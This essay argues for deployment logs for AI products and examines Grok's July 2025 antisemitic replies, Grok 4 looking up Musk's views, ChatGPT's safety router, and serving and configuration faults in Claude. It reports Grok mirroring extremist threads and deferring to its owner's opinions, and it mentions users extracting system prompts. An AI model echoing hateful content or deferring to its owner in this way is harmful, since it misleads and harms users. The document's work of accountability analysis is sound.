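The two lines were easy to confuse, even after xAI's statement. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* (2025) describes the outdated instructions as the ones that told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect statements, but that was the published line from Sunday. It also notes that the new prompt still encouraged such statements, but now only if Grok had empirical evidence for them. Evidently xAI either did not think this permission had caused the trouble or was willing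 to take the risk.

The published line may still have contributed, since it was probably in the input along with the retired instructions. xAI has not said whether it tested those instructions without the line. The line could also plausibly explain the milder behaviour that users described to Quiroz-Gutierrez, such as Grok citing the conservative Heritage Foundation to argue against electing Democrats.

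Neither the upstream update nor the published line explains everything Grok did. The Verge found that Grok had already repeated antisemitic stereotypes about Jewish executives in Hollywood between Musk's announcement on Friday and the publication of the new lines on Sunday. The upstream update came two days too late to explain that. The published line could explain it only if xAI had deployed the line before publishing it. If not, the cause was something else, possibly whatever Musk had meant by "improved". A log of deployment times would have shown whether xAI deployed the line early.

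Even an incomplete record of prompts can be useful for research. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how Times reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through the API, using dated prompts to recreate its earlier behaviour. When they asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok with the 16 May prompt replied that it couldn't answer without neutral statistics, but with the 6 July prompt it answered. Because the reporters changed the prompt themselves, their test is much better evidence of the prompt's effect than a comparison of old screenshots. But anyone who tried to recreate Grok's behaviour on 8 July from the repository would have left out the retired instructions.

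### How much of xAI's account outsiders can check

The end of the 16-hour period is easy to check. It falls at 3 pm Pacific, or 6 pm Eastern, and Czopek reports that at around 6 pm the Grok account called its earlier posts an unacceptable error. xAI is the only source for the start time. It is also the only source for the rest of the technical account, because it released neither the upstream code nor the posts and results from its ablation tests.

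Outsiders could repeat part of the ablation by adding the three lines to the published prompt of 6 July, giving Grok a thread full of extremist posts through the API and checking whether its replies were also extremist. A positive result would show that the lines can cause such replies, but not that the lines were in Grok's input on 8 July.

xAI's explanation also changed during the week. At around 6 pm on Tuesday, the Grok account blamed "an earlier model iteration". On Wednesday, Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". The later statement, as quoted in The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic racist posts*, said that the root cause was "independent of the underlying language model". The bot may have generated the Tuesday post itself, in which case it is no evidence of anything. A log with a hash for the weights would have provided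 a better test. If the hash had stayed the same from Sunday to Tuesday, new weights could not have caused the change in behaviour between those days.

The word "deprecated" implies that xAI had once used these instructions on purpose. Outsiders cannot tell whether xAI retired the line about offending people before mid-May, in which case the repository would not contain it, or used the line after that and left it out of the prompts it published at the time.

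Readers of xAI's statement cannot be sure of the instruction's exact wording. The statement quotes an instruction to "follow the tone and context" of the user, but the line it had just listed begins "Understand the tone, context and language". The quotation is probably a loose paraphrase, but the difference would matter to anyone trying to match the text against a published hash.

### Grok 4 searches for Musk's opinions

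xAI released a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July, the day after the antisemitic replies. Users soon noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's views before giving its own. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, asked whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine and told it to answer in one word. The displayed reasoning included a search of X for Musk's posts on the subject, and the answer was "Israel". In another user's run, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine".

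Willison considered whether Grok had been told to consult Musk, but neither its system prompt nor its search tool instructions, both of which it readily printed, mentioned him. His best guess was that the model "knew" it was xAI's product and that Musk owned xAI, so when someone asked for its opinion, its reasoning often led it to look up his. Grok's response to a reworded question supports this. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, rather than for Grok's own opinion, it ran several searches and produced a long comparison with a table. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), Grok also looked up Musk's views when asked about abortion, but not when asked about the best type of mango.

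xAI more or less confirmed Willison's guess. By 13 July, the published prompt contained a developer's comment that this was not the desired policy for a "truth-seeking AI" and that a fix to the underlying model was in the works. Two days later, xAI announced that it had changed the prompts, and Willison linked to the commits. One added the sentence "Responses must stem from your independent analysis", and ruled out the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI and earlier versions of Grok as a basis for answers. xAI later appended the words "even when asked" to another new instruction, and the repository recorded that edit as well.

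The repository worked much better here than it had the week before. Readers got the exact wording of the fix, with a date and a reason, and the developer's comment appeared before xAI's announcement. But they could not have learned of the problem from the published prompts, because it came from the way the model responded to them. Tech Policy Press' *Making AI safe requires more than constraining its instructions* says that prompts can show what developers intend a model to do, but not what it will do in practice. The repository also couldn't show whether xAI ever fixed the model itself, as it had promised. A hash of the weights would at least have shown when xAI replaced them.

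A related fault came from outside the configuration. Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme from 8 July. The search results had changed because people were writing about Grok. xAI had no change to log until it added an instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity.

Publishing one model's prompt can also make it harder to extract another's. A user of Grok 4 Heavy, then available only on a $300-a-month plan, reported that it refused to show its prompt. Willison first took this for deliberate secrecy, then added that it might be a display bug. When another user got Heavy to produce a prompt, Willison noted that the model might have simply searched the web and found the one for ordinary Grok 4. If xAI had published a separate hash for Heavy's prompt, the user could have checked whether the extracted prompt matched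 it.

### Logging what the model receives

Willison advised xAI to make the repository update automatically whenever the company deployed a new prompt. This would have prevented delays and forgotten files, but it might not have caught the July fault. According to xAI, a code update had brought back old instructions. If the publishing program had copied only the current prompt file, it could have published the same text before and after that update. Staff copying prompts by hand were even less likely to catch the fault, because they did not know that the old instructions were in use.

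An entry would therefore need to cover the full text the model receives and the code that assembles it. The full text cannot go into a public log because it includes the user's question and may include private memories. But xAI could log hashes of every template and stored instruction, a hash of the assembly code, and the settings that switch lines on and off. With the files behind those hashes and a copy of the user's input, an auditor could reconstruct the text exactly.

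People without access to the code would need a simpler record. Whenever xAI deployed new code or a new prompt, the deployment program could run a few fixed sample posts through the assembly code and log the resulting prompts. The table shows how this log might have looked. It uses invented hashes and is based on the assumption that xAI deployed Sunday's lines when it published them.

| Time (UTC) | Prompt template | Assembly code | Full prompt for a sample post |
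|---|---|---|---|
| Before 23:01 on 6 July | 5b12 | 77ae | d410 |
| 23:01 on 6 July | 8f3c | 77ae | 26c9 |
| 06:00 on 8 July | 8f3c | e052 | b97f |

Even in a hash-only log, the last row would have shown that the code had changed, that the template had not, and that the model was receiving a different prompt as a result. Journalists looking for the cause on Tuesday would have had a second possible explanation that day instead of almost four days later. In a readable log, the last column would have included the text of the retired instructions.

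If xAI had published the instructions, somebody would probably have read them, since The Verge reported Sunday's edit within a day. It's less clear whether that reader would have seen the danger. Unlike an order to offend people, an order to reflect the tone of a post sounds like ordinary style advice, and xAI itself needed experiments to identify it as a problem.

The sample posts would have to resemble real use. If the code added the old instructions only when Grok replied within a thread, a sample without a thread would have produced a normal prompt. A dishonest company could also write code that recognised the samples. xAI could make such cheating riskier by publishing a hash of the complete input with each public reply, with a random string added to the input so that nobody could guess the private parts. On 12 July it could then have released the input behind one of the notorious replies,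 and outsiders could have verified that the three lines were there. It could have removed the private parts only if its hashing scheme allowed for that.

The deployment program has to write the log entries itself, before the new code goes live. A log enforced this way would have guaranteed an entry for 06:00 on 8 July. It would not have stopped the July update, which xAI deployed in the ordinary way without knowing what it would do.

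### The repository in 2026

xAI's repository never became a log of this kind, and it has since fallen out of date. In autumn 2025, xAI's GitHub page gave 2 September as the date of its last update and listed 46 open issues. In November, the Future of Life Institute still credited the company with regularly releasing the "full text" of Grok's system prompt, although Willison had found a gap in July. By the end of May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks the project's activity, showed a last commit six months old and rated the maintainers' responsiveness "inactive". There is no sign that updates have resumed.

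The products have changed a good deal since July 2025. According to xAI's *Grok Voice 3.0* page, the company released Grok 4.6 on 12 August 2026 and introduced Grok Bot, a team of software agents, the same month. The company, now called SpaceXSI, announced a major update to these agents in *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026) on 2 November. People who want to see the prompts for newer versions of Grok have gone back to extracting them. *System Prompts Leaks*, a public collection, includes prompts for Grok 4.2 and its personalities.

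Some changes would have been missing from the repository even if xAI had kept it current. Between 1 and 14 November 2025, the company gradually moved users to early versions of Grok 4.1, which TechRepublic's *Grok 4.1 Now Available to All Users* calls a silent rollout. These versions had new weights, which a collection of prompts does not record. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) says that the company tested the model with "our production system prompt" and mentions a new input filter. If the card had included a hash of that prompt, readers could have matched the test results to a particular prompt.

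In July 2026, xAI published the kind of code it had left unpublished a year earlier, though for a different product. Users had discovered that Grok Build, xAI's coding tool, could upload whole directories from their computers, in one case including passwords and private keys. *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (Willison, 2026) reported that xAI disabled the feature and released the tool's entire codebase.

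## Routing rules and serving faults in ChatGPT and Claude, August to October 2025

In July 2025, xAI brought back Grok's retired instructions by updating code that sat between the user and the model. Code in the same position caused problems at two other companies over the next three months. OpenAI deliberately began sending some ChatGPT messages to a different model from the one the user had selected. Anthropic sent some Claude requests to the wrong servers, and two other faults disrupted Claude's word selection.

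### The GPT-5 router

Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT users picked a model from a menu. With GPT-5, OpenAI made the choice for them by default. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that chooses between them in real time. The router bases its choice on the type of conversation, its difficulty, the tools it may need and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI keeps training it on data from users, including how often they switch models by hand. Once a user reaches a usage limit, a smaller model takes over.

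"GPT-5" therefore names a system rather than one set of weights. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) points out that OpenAI's public description includes the routing and safety arrangements, which leaves it unclear what counts as the model.

Fortune (2025) reported that, following an uproar in the first week of GPT-5's release, OpenAI brought back GPT-4o for paying users and said it had fixed buggy routing. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who studies routing at the University of Illinois, told the magazine he believed, but couldn't confirm, that the router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that OpenAI withdrew the router about four months after the launch, although the company's release notes still mentioned automatic routing for enterprise customers in March 2026.

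### Sensitive messages

Many users cared which model answered them and had demanded GPT-4o back. On 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the company would "soon" send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, "regardless of which model a person first selected". OpenAI explained that its reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently. It gave no start date, and its model release notes for September don't mention the new routing.

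*Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* reports that on 27 September users found that ChatGPT was sending some messages to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety. They saw this in telemetry, the technical data that accompanies each request. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 28 September. He wrote that OpenAI had started testing a safety routing system for "sensitive and emotional topics", that the system chose a model separately for each message, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked.

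OpenAI had announced the practice 25 days before users found it, so "previously undisclosed" is only partly fair. But it had not disclosed the start date or the name of the model. The Decoder noted that the scope had also grown from acute distress to any conversation that touched on sensitive or emotional topics. *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT* reports that many experts and users welcomed the safety features, while some users accused OpenAI of treating adults like children.

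On 3 October, OpenAI changed where ChatGPT's router sent the sensitive parts of a conversation. If a user had selected GPT-5 Auto or any non-reasoning model, those parts would now go to GPT-5 Instant, the fast model. In that day's release note, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5 Instant, which it said now handled signs of distress as well as the reasoning model did.

OpenAI had a reasonable case for overriding users' choices. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October, reports that clinicians found 39% fewer undesired answers from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations, and 52% fewer in conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI did not say how many messages the router had moved, but it estimated that possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of messages, signs of suicidal thoughts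 in 0.05%, and signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.03%.

Because these categories overlap, they cover at most 0.09% of messages, or 900 in a million. OpenAI acknowledged that a system for detecting such rare cases has to tolerate false positives. If the system caught 90% of the 900 and wrongly flagged 0.5% of all other messages, it would flag 810 correctly and about 5,000 incorrectly. Roughly six out of seven rerouted messages would then come from people in none of these situations. The real error rates are unknown, but a rule meant for emergencies could easily affect many users who were not in one.

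### An entry for a routing rule

A readable log would state the condition for rerouting a message, the destination and the users included. Going by OpenAI's statements, its entries might have looked like this:

| Date | Condition | Destination | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| September, day unknown | Sensitive or emotional topic | A reasoning model or gpt-5-chat-safety | Those in the test |
| 3 October | The same, if the user has selected GPT-5 Auto or a non-reasoning model | GPT-5 Instant, with new weights | Everyone, in stages |

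The September entry would have given the missing start date and shown that the rule covered more than acute distress. A log containing only hashes would have shown a new routing file, and perhaps a new set of weights in service, but not which messages were now being routed to a different model.

Even the readable entry would need a hash of the classifier, the program that flags messages as sensitive, because OpenAI could widen the rule by retraining the classifier without changing the entry's wording. OpenAI trains the main router continuously, so its hash might change every day, and readers of the log would learn little from it.

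Users could not learn from such an entry which model answered a given message. The rule is the same for everyone in the test, but its result depends on the conversation and the model the user selected, and usage limits can also change the model. A public list of the router's decisions would need an entry for every message and could reveal who had discussed something sensitive. To work out the decisions themselves, users would need the classifier, which OpenAI has not released.

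Asking ChatGPT which model it is doesn't reliably identify the model that wrote the previous answer, because the router chooses a model for each message and may send the question to a different one. A label on every answer would avoid this problem. Users in September relied on something similar, the model name in the telemetry. A more formal version would be a signed receipt that names the model and the log entry under which it ran.

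### Three faults in Claude

Anthropic offers Claude through its own apps and API and through two cloud services, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. It runs the models on three kinds of chip (Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs), each of which needs its own optimisations. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), published on 17 September, describes three overlapping faults in this infrastructure.

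| Fault | Start | Models | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August; worse from 29 August | Sonnet 4 | 4 September; complete on 18 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 28 August for Opus; 2 September for Sonnet |
| Compiler error | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5; possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 September for Haiku; 12 September for Opus |

Anthropic was preparing servers for a version of Sonnet 4 with a longer, million-token context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. From 5 August, the routing software mistakenly sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to these servers. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests among servers, unintentionally sent many more short requests to them. The share reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. The postmortem does not explain why these servers gave worse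 answers to short requests.

Many more people noticed than these percentages suggest. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. If requests had been misrouted independently, a user would have had a 30% chance of at least one misrouted request after 45 requests at a rate of 0.8%, or after two at 16%. They were not independent, because the routing was "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to a wrong server, the follow-ups usually went there too. Some users therefore got a run of bad answers while others saw nothing wrong.

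The corrupted output came from a wrong setting that Anthropic deployed to its TPU servers on 25 August. A speed optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context. Users who wrote in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and programmers might get code with obvious syntax errors.

The compiler error affected how Claude chooses the next token. Claude gives every possible token a probability, discards the unlikely ones and picks at random from the rest. With a threshold of 0.99, it keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 0.99. If the candidates are "tea" (0.70), "coffee" (0.25), "water" (0.045) and "gravel" (0.005), the running total is 0.70, then 0.95, then 0.995, so the first three are kept and "gravel" is discarded.

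In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU code occasionally dropped the most likely token when the temperature was zero. The cause was a mismatch in rounding. The model computes probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the chip's processor is built for 32 bits, and the compiler (the program that translates code into instructions for the chip) moved some steps to 32 bits for speed. Near 0.7, neighbouring values in the 16-bit format are about 0.004 apart, so the format stores 0.702 as 0.703125. In a simplified version of the bug, the most likely token is "tea", with a probability of 0.702. One step rounds the highest probability to 0.703125, and another searches the unrounded probabilities for a token at least that likely and finds none. Anthropic added a workaround.

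On 26 August 2025, Anthropic deployed new code to fix the rounding problem and removed the workaround, which seemed unnecessary by then. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug. To save time, the code found the most likely tokens with an approximate method that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely ones. For some model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together), the compiled version returned completely wrong results and could drop the most likely token. The bug came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic eventually switched to an exact method, which no longer slowed the servers down much.

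### Why the diagnosis took weeks

The first complaints, in early August, looked like normal variation in user feedback, and Anthropic began to investigate only when complaints became more frequent towards the end of the month. Its tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to users' conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. The reports were confusing because each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. When complaints surged on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change.

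Anthropic published what it knew in stages. In a notice of 29 August, preserved in IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025), it attributed degraded answers from Opus 4.1 to a rollout of the "inference stack", meaning the serving code. The dates in the notice match those of the corrupted output. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, put the duration at 56.5 hours and found the notice remarkable because complaints about degraded models often turn out to be unfounded. On 9 September, Anthropic's status page gave dates for two bugs, one of which was the misrouting.

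By then some users suspected that Anthropic was degrading Claude on purpose. *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), a blog post of 9 September, noted that Anthropic had tightened usage limits on 28 August, and raised the possibility that it had also degraded the models to manage load. It demanded "the change logs, the routing percentages, the exact rollout times". Anthropic replied in the postmortem that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

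### What a log would have added

The weights never changed, so a log of weights alone would have shown no change and made users' complaints look mistaken. A log that also covered serving code, settings and routing would have had entries on or near 5, 25, 26 and 29 August. The 5 August entry would have appeared 35 days before Anthropic published that date. Even if the log had contained only hashes, users could have looked for the cause in the servers instead of arguing about the model.

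A configuration log could have helped Sonnet 4 users most. Anthropic removed the faulty TPU setting from Opus 4.1 on 28 August but left it on Sonnet 4 until 2 September. If the log had listed each model's settings, a reader of the 29 August notice could have seen that Sonnet 4 had received the same change on 25 August and still had it.

Log entries would also have settled some discrepancies in the dates. The postmortem gives both 25 and 26 August for the code that exposed the compiler error. It gives 28 August as the end of the corruption of Opus 4, but the notice Willison quoted on 30 August described the rollback of Opus 4 as still in progress. The postmortem is dated 17 September but gives 18 September as the day the routing fix was complete on Bedrock, so Anthropic must have either predicted that date or added it later.

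A log might have increased the suspicion of deliberate degradation before easing it. An entry for a load-balancing change on 29 August, the day after the new usage limits, would have looked like evidence of it. A log showing unchanged weights would have ruled out a secret switch to a smaller model, but only for readers who trusted the log to be complete.

### What the company deployed and what happened

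A log entry records what a company deployed, which can differ from what it intended. The 29 August entry would presumably have described a new way of spreading traffic. It would not have mentioned short requests going to long-context servers, because nobody at Anthropic intended that. A readable entry for 26 August would have described a bug fix and the removal of an obsolete workaround, which sounds like an improvement. The faulty approximation was older than either, so its own entry, if there was one, would have appeared many months earlier.

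A latent bug caused a similar outage at Google Cloud. According to Google's account, which Willison quotes, the company shipped the faulty code on 29 May 2025, but the code did not run until a later policy change. A reader who checked only the changes made on the day of the outage would have found the policy change and missed the code.

Enforcing the configuration log would not have stopped any of Anthropic's three faults. The long-context servers would have been in the log, so a misrouted request would still have reached a logged server. The wrong setting and the new sampling code would also have passed the check, because Anthropic deployed both itself.

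Receipts like those that would help ChatGPT users could have exposed the misrouting. Someone who sent a two-line question and got a receipt listing the million-token configuration would have had good reason to ask why. By comparing receipts, users could also have found that the bad answers came disproportionately from those servers. Receipts would have helped less with the compiler error, because the same code produced both good and bad answers. At most, users could have found that bad answers became more common after 26 August.

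Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026) attributes about two hours of increased errors on 12 and 13 January 2026 to a configuration mismatch between servers, which made the load balancer overload some of them. If every server had reported the hash of its own configuration, the log might have shown two values where engineers expected one. A log that recorded only the intended configuration would not have shown the mismatch.

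### Relevant entries among routine ones

Anthropic has not published how often it changes its serving code, but it often makes changes to improve efficiency, according to the notice preserved by IsDown. If it makes ten a day, the log would have about 310 entries from 5 August to 4 September, four of them relevant here. A reader who started from the surge of complaints on 29 August and went back to 25 August would find 50 entries, three of them relevant. To reach the original routing fault, the reader would have to go through 250.

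In a hash-only log, these entries would all look equally important. With ten entries a day, every surge of complaints would also follow some change, even a surge with no technical cause. Each entry therefore needs a label showing at least which model, chip and cloud service it applies to, so that readers can exclude most entries. For example, the corrupted output and the compiler error did not affect Bedrock or Vertex AI, so a user who saw the same symptoms there could have ruled out both. Product labels also matter because Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces later complaints to changes that did not affect the API.

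Separate entries for each platform make the log longer. Five models, three kinds of chip and three ways of reaching Claude give up to 45 combinations, though Anthropic may not use them all. But the misrouting shows why the distinctions are necessary. On Bedrock it began on 12 August and peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. On Vertex AI it lasted from 27 August to 16 September and affected fewer than one request in 250,000. An entry that read only "routing fixed, 4 September" would have misled Bedrock customers, who had to wait up to two more weeks for the fix. Amazon and Google would have to write or confirm the entries for the parts of the service they run.

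Anthropic's engineers presumably had complete deployment records and could read the code behind every change, yet they missed the connection on 29 August. Outsiders with a public log would have had less information in most respects, but they had their own conversations, which the engineers often could not see. A user who got a stray Thai word in an answer on the evening of 25 August could have compared its time with that of the new TPU setting and reported both to Anthropic. Users had no such log, but Anthropic credited their detailed reports with helping it identify and isolate the bugs.

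## Reasoning settings and the software around the model, January to April 2026

Early in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reduced how long their models reason before answering, and OpenAI lowered one setting by mistake. Anthropic also made two other harmful changes to Claude Code. Unlike the servers behind Anthropic's 2025 faults, Claude Code runs largely on users' own computers and has a public changelog. Developers could have read about some of these changes on the day they took effect, so the episode is a good test of whether people read what companies publish.

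### ChatGPT's thinking times

Since September 2025, ChatGPT users have been able to choose how long a reasoning model thinks. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, the levels included Light, Standard and Extended, and some plans also had Heavy. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced the thinking time for Light and Standard because users preferred faster answers, and unintentionally reduced it for Extended too. It made another small cut to Standard on 3 February and restored Extended on 4 February, 25 days after the mistake.

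OpenAI described all of this in a single release note headed 4 February. The line for 10 January contains the words "which we have now fixed", so OpenAI can't have published it in that form before the fix. It may have posted an earlier version, but there is no sign of one. Users therefore probably learned of the January cuts 25 days late and of the February cut a day late.

It is harder to establish when users first noticed. In the OpenAI forum thread *Model selection not being honored*, users complained that GPT-5.2 Thinking sometimes answered instantly, but those complaints began in December 2025, before the change. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 Extended thinking webchat has unworkably slow token (4 tps) generation*, is mainly about slow output. One user there found that Heavy thinking took 10 to 15 minutes on the kind of task that used to take 30, and couldn't tell whether the model had become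 faster or was reasoning less. No dated complaint about the Extended cut itself is known, and OpenAI did not say whether users or its own staff discovered the mistake.

Users had little chance of recognising it because thinking time varies from question to question and a quicker answer looks like better service. People had the same trouble with a later model. In *ChatGPT 5.4 Pro Standard Mode*, one user suspected that OpenAI had reduced the deep reasoning but could not see the settings.

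OpenAI publishes more exact times when a change breaks the service. On 3 February, the day of the second cut to Standard, a faulty configuration change disrupted logins and conversations. OpenAI (2026) put the start at 12:12 pm Pacific time and full recovery at 3:05 pm.

### An entry for 10 January

OpenAI has not published the values behind its thinking levels. With invented numbers for the relative amount of reasoning, a readable log might have had this entry:

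| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Old value | New value |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 20 | 15 |
| Standard | 50 | 35 |
| Extended | 100 | 70 |
| Heavy | 200 | 200 |

If the entry had also stated its purpose as "faster answers on Light and Standard", anyone who read it on 10 January could have seen that the Extended row did not belong there. Without a stated purpose, a reader could not have known that the cut was a mistake, but somebody who had chosen Extended to get more reasoning would have had good reason to ask about it. The user on the forum could have found an answer in the Heavy row, at least about the setting.

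As with Grok's prompts, a program would have to write the log entry, because an engineer writing it by hand would probably have listed only the two settings OpenAI meant to change.

A hash of the whole settings file would have been much less useful than a readable log, which would have shown Extended return to 100. The hash would have changed on 10 January, 3 February and 4 February, but it would never have returned to its original value because Light and Standard stayed lower. It therefore could not have confirmed that Extended was back to normal.

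### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code is mostly a harness. It assembles the model's input, carries out the model's tool calls (requests to read or edit a file or run a command) and sends back the results. Anthropic releases a new version of Claude Code nearly every day.

Complaints about its quality increased in March 2026. On 23 April Anthropic traced them to three changes, none of which affected the weights or the API.

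The earliest change concerned effort, the setting that controls how much the model reasons. When Anthropic introduced Opus 4.6 in February, it set the default in Claude Code to high. Some users then found that the model thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the model at medium effort was slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks, so the company made medium the default on 4 March. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people stayed on medium, and the company reversed its decision on 7 April.

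The postmortem gives that date, but Anthropic's *Changelog* says the 7 April version raised the default for Team and Enterprise customers and for people who use an API key or a cloud provider. It doesn't mention Pro and Max, the plans for individuals. Their default rose in version 2.1.117, released on 22 April, according to NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.117*. Anthropic's *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* (2026) lists the same change. So many individual subscribers apparently kept the lower default for two weeks longer than the postmortem implies, unless Anthropic had already raised it for them from its servers.

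The second change, on 26 March, introduced a bug in how Claude Code handles earlier reasoning. The program normally sends this reasoning back to the model on every turn, so that the reasons for each edit remain available. Anthropic's servers cache a processed copy of the input so that the next request needs less processing, but they discard the copy when a session has been idle for a while and must process the whole history again when it resumes. To save some of this work, Anthropic decided that Claude Code should drop the old reasoning once if a session had been idle for more than an hour, and then go back to sending everything.

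Claude Code should have dropped the old reasoning once and kept everything new, but a bug made it drop reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. If a developer returned from lunch to a session with five blocks of reasoning, the program then kept only the latest block each time, so by the eighth block the model had lost the sixth, written only minutes earlier. The model still had a record of its edits, but no longer had its reasons for making them. If the developer sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn disappeared. Users noticed that Claude forgot things, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools. Because the input kept changing, requests also kept missing the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some people reached their usage limits sooner. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

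On 16 April Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length. That day the company also added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final responses to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. During its investigation Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of tests. One evaluation, which it did not name, showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April.

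### Why it looked like one decline

The three changes reached different people at different times. The table shows this for two hypothetical developers who use Opus 4.6 throughout and never change the effort setting. One has a Team plan and starts a new session for each task, while the other has a Max plan and keeps returning to old sessions. The dates for effort changes come from the changelog.

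| Dates | Team plan, new sessions | Max plan, old sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 25 March | medium effort | medium effort |
| 26 March to 6 April | medium effort | medium effort, lost reasoning |
| 7 to 9 April | no fault | medium effort, lost reasoning |
| 10 to 15 April | no fault | medium effort |
| 16 to 19 April | brevity line | medium effort, brevity line |
| 20 and 21 April | no fault | medium effort |

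On 8 April, one of the two users would have said that Claude Code had recovered, and the other that it was worse than ever. A week and a half later, both would have said it was bad, for partly different reasons. A user who had set effort to high and always started new sessions would have seen nothing wrong until 16 April. Because thousands of such reports were mixed together, Anthropic at first found them hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback.

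Anthropic's tests showed a small loss from the effort change, but the company thought the extra speed was worth it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* is therefore not quite right in stating that internal testing failed to catch any of the three issues.

The reasoning bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and staff who used the program themselves. Some of those staff were not using the version that customers had, and two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One of them, a change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most terminal sessions. The bug also appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, which Anthropic called a corner case. But such sessions were common for Willison, who had 11 open when he read the postmortem and estimated that he prompted more in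 old sessions than in new ones.

Anthropic missed the effect of the brevity instruction because its tests were too narrow. It had tried the new prompt internally for weeks, and results did not worsen on any of the tests it ran.

### Who read the changelog

Only the effort change appeared in the public changelog when it took effect. According to the 4 March entry, which NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68* passed on within hours, Opus 4.6 now defaulted to medium effort for Max and Team subscribers. The entry included instructions for changing the setting, but it omitted Sonnet 4.6, which the postmortem lists as affected, and other customers who had been on medium effort, according to the April entries.

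*Claude Code Daily Briefing* (2026) correctly reported the new default on 5 March. *Claude Code v2.1.68 Released* (2026), a summary of the same release, misread the line about the default and announced under a separate heading that Opus 4.6 had become the default model. When Anthropic raised effort for some customers on 7 April, Claude Code Cheat Sheet's *Mantle for Bedrock, smarter defaults, and cleaner hooks* (2026) reported the change the next day.

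Many of the people affected did not read the entry. In *Claude Code Defaults to Medium Effort Now. Here's How to Fix It*, Chaban (2026) described noticing shallower plans and missed edge cases before finding the cause. Writing on 12 March, eight days after the entry, Chaban complained that Anthropic had changed the default "quietly", although Anthropic had also announced the change in a dialog inside the program. One commenter on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, still didn't know about the new default until output quality "nosedived", and lost perhaps a day of work.

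People can easily miss a changelog line about effort. Anthropic's changelog lists 22 releases between 26 March and 18 April. In the release that raised effort for Pro and Max subscribers, that change is the 14th of 28 lines, between faster program lookups on Windows and a fix for expired logins.

The changelog did not include the other two changes. The entries for the two 26 March releases have no line about clearing old reasoning. The 10 April list has more than 40 lines, and none describes the fix. One line concerns a different bug that also lost context in resumed sessions, and a careful reader could easily have mistaken it for the fix.

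The brevity instruction is also missing from the entries for 16 April. When Anthropic removed it four days later, *Claude Code Digest* (2026) described the release as "focusing entirely on startup latency and memory management". A Japanese summary on *Claude Code Changelog* (2026) also lists security and display fixes, but no change to the prompt. Both sites presumably missed the removal because Anthropic's own notes left it out.

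Outsiders could still get the prompt text from the program. By September 2025, *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) was comparing versions line by line. Piebald promises to publish the prompts in *claude code system prompts* within minutes of every release, and the collection covered 157 versions by 18 April 2026. marckrenn runs a similar tool, *claude code changelog*, which automatically posts the differences on X. Together these form an unofficial, readable log, and anyone following it should have been able to see the brevity line on 16 April. Nobody is known to have warned that the line would make Claude worse at programming.

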